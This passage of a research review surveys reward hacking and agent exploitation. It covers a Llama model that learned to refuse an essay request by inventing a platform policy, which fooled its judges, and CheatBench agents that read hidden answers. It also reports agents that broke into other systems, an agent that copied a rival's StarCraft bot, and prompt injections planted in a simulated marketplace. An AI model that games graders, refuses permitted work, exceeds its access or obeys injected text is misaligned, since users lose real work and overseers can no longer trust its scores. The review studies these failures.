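Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied judges that reason before giving a score. They used Gao and colleagues' method, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained three language models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

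When the judges gave a score without reasoning, every language model eventually got high scores from its own judge while its scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising, and after about 700 to 1,000 training steps they rose much faster.

The apparent success was an exploit. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse requests. When asked for a 350-word essay about good habits, it claimed that platform policy barred it from writing essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal and made up a policy that prohibited exactly this request. The researchers read 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

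The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to a baseline model's about 90 percent of the time. This placed the Llama model above Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. The Llama model scored only 39 percent on harder prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86 percent on them with a similar trick.

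This is the closest counterpart so far to the cyclic attack. A weak system outscored much stronger ones without doing the task, and the exploit also worked on a judge the system had not been trained against. The exploit arose from ordinary training for a high score, unlike the deliberate attacks on reward models.

It also exposes a weakness in the method that Gao and colleagues introduced. A rising gold score is evidence of better answers only if the exploit doesn't fool the gold model too. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers also didn't predict how training would turn out. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet models trained on the larger judge ended with much lower gold scores.

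### Cheating by current agents

Researchers have long collected stories of AI systems that satisfy a goal in an unintended way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 such stories from over 100 researchers, including one about a program that faked success in a video game by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations within the game. These stories are good evidence that the behavior occurs, but not of how often it occurs.

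*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine current agents cheat. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work but contains a clue to a shortcut. In one, a manager wants to assess the agent's skill at designing proteins, and an old log reveals where a colleague's designs are. Reading the designs counts as cheating, but finding the log doesn't. The overall score in the table is an average over ten categories, four of which are shown. All except sycophancy are the percentage of cases in which the agent tried to cheat.

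| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Creative writing | Software engineering | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 0 | 50 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 35 | 0 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 53 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 100 | 68 | 35 |
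| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 100 | 5 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 15 | 11 |

The sycophancy score measures how far an agent's estimate of a probability moves toward the user's stated view or interest.

These rates describe agents under unusual pressure, since several of the tasks could not be completed honestly. The program that checks the protein designs accepts only the colleague's sequences, and a jigsaw task rejects the true number of pieces. The agents had no way to know that honest work would fail, so it doesn't excuse them, but they would probably cheat less often on tasks they could complete honestly. In one case, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected, wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's file, and then opened it in its next action.

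A model's cheating rate depends on the setting in which it is measured, and small changes to that setting can have large effects. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 47 to 3 and Fable 5.1's from 46 to 13, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75 to 59. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate rose from 42 to 97 percent when Phan and colleagues replaced the software through which it used its tools.

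Greater capability seems to have increased cheating in some respects. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three recent agents, and acted on fewer of those they found. But the trend isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 49 percent of cases on average across the nine categories other than sycophancy, while its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 11 percent.

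Developers have reported similar behavior outside such benchmarks. Phan and colleagues recount that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had also learned to raise their honesty score by adding excessive disclaimers. In August 2026, OpenAI described an incident, to which reward gaming contributed, in which agents it was testing with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into another company's systems.

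### Which failures resemble the Go exploits

People often call all of this reward hacking, but it includes three different problems:

- **Grader error:** a learned grader gives a high score to an answer that the people or model it learned from would reject.
- **Loophole:** a hand-written test lets someone pass without doing the intended work.
- **Approval gap:** people approve of something that isn't good, so even a grader that predicts their approval perfectly encourages the wrong behavior.

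Gao and colleagues mention a well-known example of an approval gap, in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. They could not detect such a gap in their own experiments because they defined the gold model's score as the truth.

| Case | Problem |
|---|---|
| Falling gold scores in the experiments of Gao and colleagues | Grader error |
| High rewards for gibberish or missing punctuation | Grader error |
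| "Solution" accepted as a correct answer | Grader error |
| Refusals based on an invented policy | Grader error |
| Excessive disclaimers in Anthropic's training run | Probably grader error |
| CheatBench agents that read hidden answers | Loophole |
| OpenAI's agents that broke into other systems | Loophole |
| Estimates that move toward the user's view | Probably an approval gap |
| The robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball | Approval gap |

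Only grader errors closely parallel the Go exploits. As with KataGo, the target is a learned system that is right in nearly all the cases it normally encounters, and the exploit steers it into cases it misjudges. The invented policy is a slightly less pure example because it also relies on text that falsely marks the end of the answer.

CheatBench's high rates are therefore poor evidence about the robustness of neural networks. Even a perfectly robust grader wouldn't stop an agent from copying a colleague's protein design, but locking the file would. The rates do show that many current agents will pursue high scores in ways their users would object to, which makes any errors in their graders more dangerous.

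An approval gap is harder to deal with, because more feedback from the same people only teaches the grader to reproduce their mistakes more accurately. Agents that favor the user's opinion probably learned to do so partly because people tend to prefer agreeable answers. Greenblatt set this case aside as a separate problem.

### How well the remedies work

Fresh human labels are the remedy that Greenblatt relied on. Gao and colleagues predicted their effect from the curve for reinforcement learning. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds and train a new reward model for each, true reward should increase by

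β × d × ln k

With β at 0.4 and d at 4.5, for example, three rounds would add about 2 standard deviations compared with a single round, if every new reward model is as good for its round as the first one was. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in a simulation. Overoptimization shrank over the rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three, and some overoptimization always remained. Greenblatt was right that fresh labels help, but the labels in this simulation came from a gold model, so the result isn't evidence about approval gaps.

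Developers can also retrain a grader on the exploits they find. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the team added about 1,000 bad answers from the attack to the training data and then attacked the new reward model. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. This is better than in Go, where nine rounds were not enough, but the team used the same kind of attack each time. Language models could then train on the retrained reward model's scores for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

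An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Early studies, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), together found that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. Some ensembles also subtract points when their members disagree. In the tests with deliberate attacks, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among the attack's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting blatant exploits but not for judging the quality of ordinary answers. Members of an ensemble can also share weaknesses. The Llama model's invented policies fooled its own judge as well as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a panel of all three would have approved them.

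The evidence for drift penalties is weaker than their popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty didn't prevent reward hacking by models trained with non-reasoning judges. A penalty can still help a developer who knows roughly where true reward peaks, but finding that peak requires a trustworthy measure of quality.

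Longer reasoning by the grader has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that judges that reasoned for about 980 tokens led to higher gold scores than those that used about 40 or 200, but the high-scoring responses included the invented policies. Giving a judge that didn't reason a detailed list of criteria for each request improved its agreement with the gold judge but didn't prevent reward hacking. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and took a majority vote of five attempts, the large Qwen model accepted 51 percent of empty answers, down from 67 percent, but the small one accepted 40 percent, up from 13 percent.

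Narrowing the judge's task reduced errors more in mathematics than in open-ended reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, so that the judge only had to compare the response with the reference answer, the large Qwen model's error rate fell from 88 percent to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62 to 50 percent on open-ended reasoning questions. A conventional program can make the comparison without learned judgment, but it may fail to recognize correct answers written in an unexpected form. One such program correctly graded 67 percent of the answers in a standard test of graders, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4o.

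## AI agents that exploit other AI agents in markets and contests

A reward model and the language model that trains on its scores usually belong to the same developer, who can fix the reward model when the language model exploits it. But AI agents that trade or compete with one another work for different people. If a selling agent finds a phrase that makes a buying agent overpay, the selling agent's owner has an incentive to keep it secret.

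An agent can win money or rank from another without exploiting it, simply by being better at a task such as negotiating. When people attack an agent directly, they can reveal a flaw, but this doesn't show that another AI would find it.

In Go, an amateur won games against the cyclic adversary, which showed that the adversary had not beaten KataGo through skill at Go. Few experiments with trading agents include a comparison like this, so deciding whether an agent won by skill or by exploiting its opponent often takes some judgment.

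### Bargaining between buyers and sellers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 80 percent of the wholesale cost to 120 percent of the retail price. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself.

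One study compared DeepSeek-R1 with three weaker models in 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed, to measure how much a weak agent costs its owner. Against the same strong seller, weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 did. Weak sellers accepted prices 7 to 14 percent lower. Within one family of models, those with more parameters generally got better deals in both roles, so the losses seem to reflect a difference in skill rather than a blind spot.

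Buyers had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. The seller then made offers close to that figure, and some buyers agreed to pay more than the retail price, even though they knew what it was. A buyer that didn't haggle at all would have paid the retail price, so poor haggling can't explain this. The sellers needed no special training to exploit this flaw, since asking about a customer's budget is an ordinary sales technique. Only the weaker models overpaid in this way, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not.

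Stronger negotiators were not always more reliable. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, but as a buyer it exceeded its budget in 2.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. A seller that learned what triggers these mistakes could profit from them even against a very capable buyer, although Zhu and colleagues did not train sellers to look for such triggers.

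*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply contracts and also found that capability mattered most. More capable models obtained more of the available gains from trade and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

Similar differences appear when the goods are real. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals in the version of the market that counted. In two other versions, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

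For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner more than 10% of a typical price. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Opus was simply the better agent here, but the result also matters for exploitation, because people who can't detect a 10 percent loss are unlikely to report an exploit that costs them 2 percent.

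A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books on behalf of employees in six offices. The researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did. The markets fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what the employees liked, not because they traded badly.

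### Manipulative sellers in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a larger market at Microsoft, with up to 100 buying agents and 300 businesses. Each buying agent was supposed to find a restaurant or contractor that met all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one.

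In one set of tests, a business put manipulative text in its description. Some descriptions contained fake awards or reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive descriptions included prompt injections, such as a false emergency notice telling buying agents not to contact any competitor.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations, and GPT-4.1 did nearly as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable mainly to the false emergency notice. Prompt injections often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models to the manipulative business. Yet when GPT-4o had to run its own searches, its customers still did better than they would have by buying from the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring amenities such as parking, so it was a fairly competent agent with a serious flaw. The models that resisted, however, were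 mostly newer and stronger.

The researchers wrote the manipulative descriptions themselves, so these tests are closer to a person attacking an agent than to one agent learning to exploit another.

Every model tested also favored the first offer it received. Buying agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to manipulation, was among the worst, and in some conditions it always took the first offer. This result is the most like the one in Go, because a capable agent that withstands the obvious attacks still has a simple weakness.

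Taking the first offer harms customers when a worse business replies faster, and Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more from quick replies than from better products. A dishonest seller could also crowd the search results with poor options. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

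The agents in this market did not learn from experience, so the study doesn't show a seller discovering either trick. But a seller could exploit this flaw without knowing it exists, because replying faster is an obvious thing to try.

### Contests between models

In October 2026, an AI seemed to cheat against its rivals in a StarCraft contest. *스타크래프트 1000판 연패 위기 몰린 GPT-6 아스트라…남의 코드 슬쩍 베끼다 딱 걸렸다* (유, 2026) describes the contest, StarSkirmish, in which each language model has one hour to write and test a program, or bot, that plays the game. GPT-6 Astra's bot lost so badly to bots written by people that the organizer expected it to finish with no wins and 1,000 losses. Astra then downloaded Stardust, the top-rated human-written bot, and tried to substitute it for its own.

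The organizer noticed and restored the earlier version. Astra went back to improving its own code and finished first among the AI entrants. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) attributes the copying to frustration, while 유 argues more plausibly that copying was just the quickest way to a higher win rate.

Astra broke the rules, but it did not exploit a specific weakness in its rival. The copied bot would have won because it was stronger, just as Astra's first bot lost because it was weaker. The incident is more like the case of the agents that read a colleague's protein designs than the cyclic attack. A contest of this kind could still produce a real adversarial policy, because anyone who can download Stardust can play thousands of practice games against it and write a bot that beats it but loses to everything else.

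In *LLM Skirmish*, a similar contest in which models write code to control armies, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of 100 matches. Such a high win rate against several opponents suggests general strength. But a table of total wins can hide an exploit, because a bot that beats only the champion would still finish near the bottom. To find such exploits, organizers would need to look for cycles in the head-to-head results.

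Agents can also lose money when nobody is exploiting them. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, and the businesses often went bankrupt through ordinary coordination failures. A loss in a market of agents therefore doesn't by itself prove that another agent caused it.

### Trading programs, pricing programs and a shop

Financial markets provide the best evidence from outside the laboratory, though most of it concerns programs with hand-written rules. Many trading programs treat a large number of buy orders as a sign that the price will rise. A manipulator can exploit this by spoofing, which means offering to sell a few contracts slightly above the current price and then placing large buy orders that it intends to cancel. The manipulator sells its contracts to other programs that have raised their bids, and it cancels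 the large orders a fraction of a second later.

In 2015 a US jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with a program built for that purpose. The program had made about $1.4 million in less than three months. This is a clear case of one program profiting from a predictable mistake by other capable programs, including those of sophisticated trading firms. But Coscia had designed the trick, and his program only carried it out at high speed.

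People can do the same by hand. Two Norwegian day traders worked out how an American broker's program adjusted its prices for thinly traded shares, and used small trades to move those prices in their favor. Like Pelrine in his games against KataGo, they beat a program by learning how it would respond. A court in Oslo convicted them in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

The evidence about pricing programs is less direct. In 2011, two booksellers' programs on Amazon each set the price of a biology book as a multiple of the other's, one at 0.9983 and the other at about 1.27. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book was eventually listed at more than 23 million dollars. Both rules might have worked well against an ordinary competitor, and neither seller was trying to exploit the other.

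In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an Amazon algorithm identified products for which rival stores would follow a price increase, and that this earned Amazon more than a billion dollars. Amazon says the agency mischaracterized the tool, which the company had stopped using. Even if the allegation is true, the rivals' programs also charged higher prices, so those stores may have benefited too, at shoppers' expense.

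The exploiters of language-model agents in real businesses have mostly been people. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an agent running a small shop in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Another AI agent could presumably have used the same arguments, but nobody tested that.

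The evidence is thinnest for deployed agents that profit by sending hostile instructions to other agents. Prompt injection works often enough in tests to make this plausible, but there is little public evidence of it in real markets, and none that shows how often it happens. A low number of reported cases would be weak evidence that these attacks are rare, because companies rarely publish such losses and *Project Deal* suggests that the owners of the losing agents may never notice them.

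### A 2 percent flaw in a million agents

Suppose a million people use the same buying agent, and each makes 50 purchases of $100 a year through it. Sellers then discover wording that makes the agent pay 2 percent too much. The flaw costs each user $2 per purchase, or $100 a year, and all users together $100 million a year.

The total would be far smaller if the agents had unrelated quirks, each equally likely to cost its owner 100 dollars a year or save the same amount. Most of these gains and losses would cancel out, and the typical size of the total for N agents would be 100 × √N dollars.

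| Number of agents | Total loss from a shared flaw | Typical total from unrelated quirks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | $100 million | $100,000 |

A shared flaw is also worth much more to an attacker. Nobody would spend a million dollars to find a trick that earns 100 dollars a year from one agent, but a seller that handles 5 percent of all these purchases would earn 5 million dollars a year from the same trick.

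An individual owner would struggle to detect the flaw. If fair deals vary by about 10 percent around the usual price, an average overpayment of 2 percent stands out only after about 100 purchases, which would take two years. The company that supplies the agent would see about 137,000 purchases a day and could detect the problem almost immediately if it knew the usual prices and was allowed to examine its customers' deals. It could then correct every copy with one update. An exploit is therefore more profitable when many agents are identical, but it is also much easier to find and fix if somebody collects the data.

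A loss of 2 percent is well within the 10 percent per trade that FAR.AI's essay describes as tolerable. That seems reasonable for a household, but a shop that buys goods for 97 dollars and sells them for 100 would lose nearly two thirds of its profit if its agent paid 2 percent too much.

In experiments with groups of Claude agents, Anthropic found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). It warns that behavior that is harmless in one agent may compound across many. Multiplying the damage from one agent by the number of agents could therefore underestimate the total.

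### What makes exploitation easier or harder outside games

Repeated dealings let sellers experiment. A seller with 5 percent of the purchases in the example would need less than five months to get a million trials, about as many as the cyclic adversary had. If it varied its wording each time and kept whatever sold best, it could discover an exploit through ordinary market testing, without intending to attack anyone.

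The seller can do all this in private if the buying agent runs on an open-weight model or shares a flaw with one, as FineArt did with open Go programs.

A buying agent could learn from its bad deals, whereas KataGo couldn't learn from its losses during the attack. According to FAR.AI's essay, this is easier than making a system robust from the start, but a seller could deliberately teach the agent bad habits by choosing what to show it.

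Reputation and law help only when someone notices the loss and can identify who caused it. A shop that openly cheats agents will lose customers, but one that overcharges them by 2 percent may not. The law is also hard to apply to exploits that consist of permitted actions. Spoofing is illegal in the United States because the trader places orders without intending to fill them, but a seller that replies quickly to a buyer that always takes the first offer deceives no one.

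The largest difference from Go is that a buying agent can refuse to trade, whereas KataGo had to keep playing. The agent's owner can also set a spending limit outside the model, where no conversation can change it. This limit caps the loss from a single deal even if the agent misjudges the deal completely. Relying on the agent to refuse is less reliable, because it first has to recognize a bad deal. In the bargaining experiments, one small model agreed to exceed its budget in almost 12 percent of cases, although its instructions told it to refuse.

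### Three outcomes if robustness is never solved

FAR.AI's essay also considers what might happen if even very advanced AI systems remain exploitable. They might exploit one another constantly, deter one another through the threat of retaliation, or agree not to attack.

Constant exploitation depends on attackers finding new flaws at least as fast as defenders fix old ones, and on victims continuing to take part. The second condition is doubtful in a consumer market, where people who keep losing money can go back to shopping for themselves. It is more likely to hold where withdrawing is impossible or very damaging, as when an AI system runs a power grid or a country's defenses. According to the essay, conflicts between AI systems might mostly transfer wealth and destroy less than conventional wars do. That would make this outcome less terrible, though still unpleasant for whoever has the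 weaker systems.

Deterrence works only if a victim can detect an attack, identify the attacker and retaliate hard enough to make the attack not worthwhile. This is easier with nuclear weapons, because few countries have them and others can usually see where a missile came from. The essay accepts that attacks on computer systems are different, because almost anyone can launch one and the source is hard to identify. A wrong guess about the source could start the conflict that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Deterrence is also a poor defense against small thefts, because a company that discovered it was losing 2 dollars a purchase would not cripple a rival's systems in response.

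Agreement assumes that most parties would lose from open conflict, which seems right, and that each can check whether the others keep their promises. The essay suggests that AI systems might modify themselves so that they provably could not attack any other signatory, but acknowledges that verifying such a change could be difficult. Deciding what the agreement forbids is an earlier problem. Everyone could agree to ban injected instructions, but it is hard to distinguish a seller that asks about a buyer's budget from one that is exploiting the buyer's tendency to reveal it.

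Limited agreements are more realistic, and the owner of a marketplace can impose them. The owner can remove sellers that use fake awards, or hold back all offers for a minute so that the fastest seller gains nothing from its speed. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue for designing such markets deliberately. Otherwise, they expect an economy of AI agents to emerge spontaneously, with few barriers between it and the human economy, so that a failure among agents could spread to people who never used one.

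The essay mentions one more possibility, in which a single AI system gains such a large lead that weaker attackers can't hurt it. This would end the mutual exploitation but give whoever controls that system a great deal of power. The scenario also assumes that a large lead in capability protects against weaker opponents, but KataGo lost to a much weaker program.
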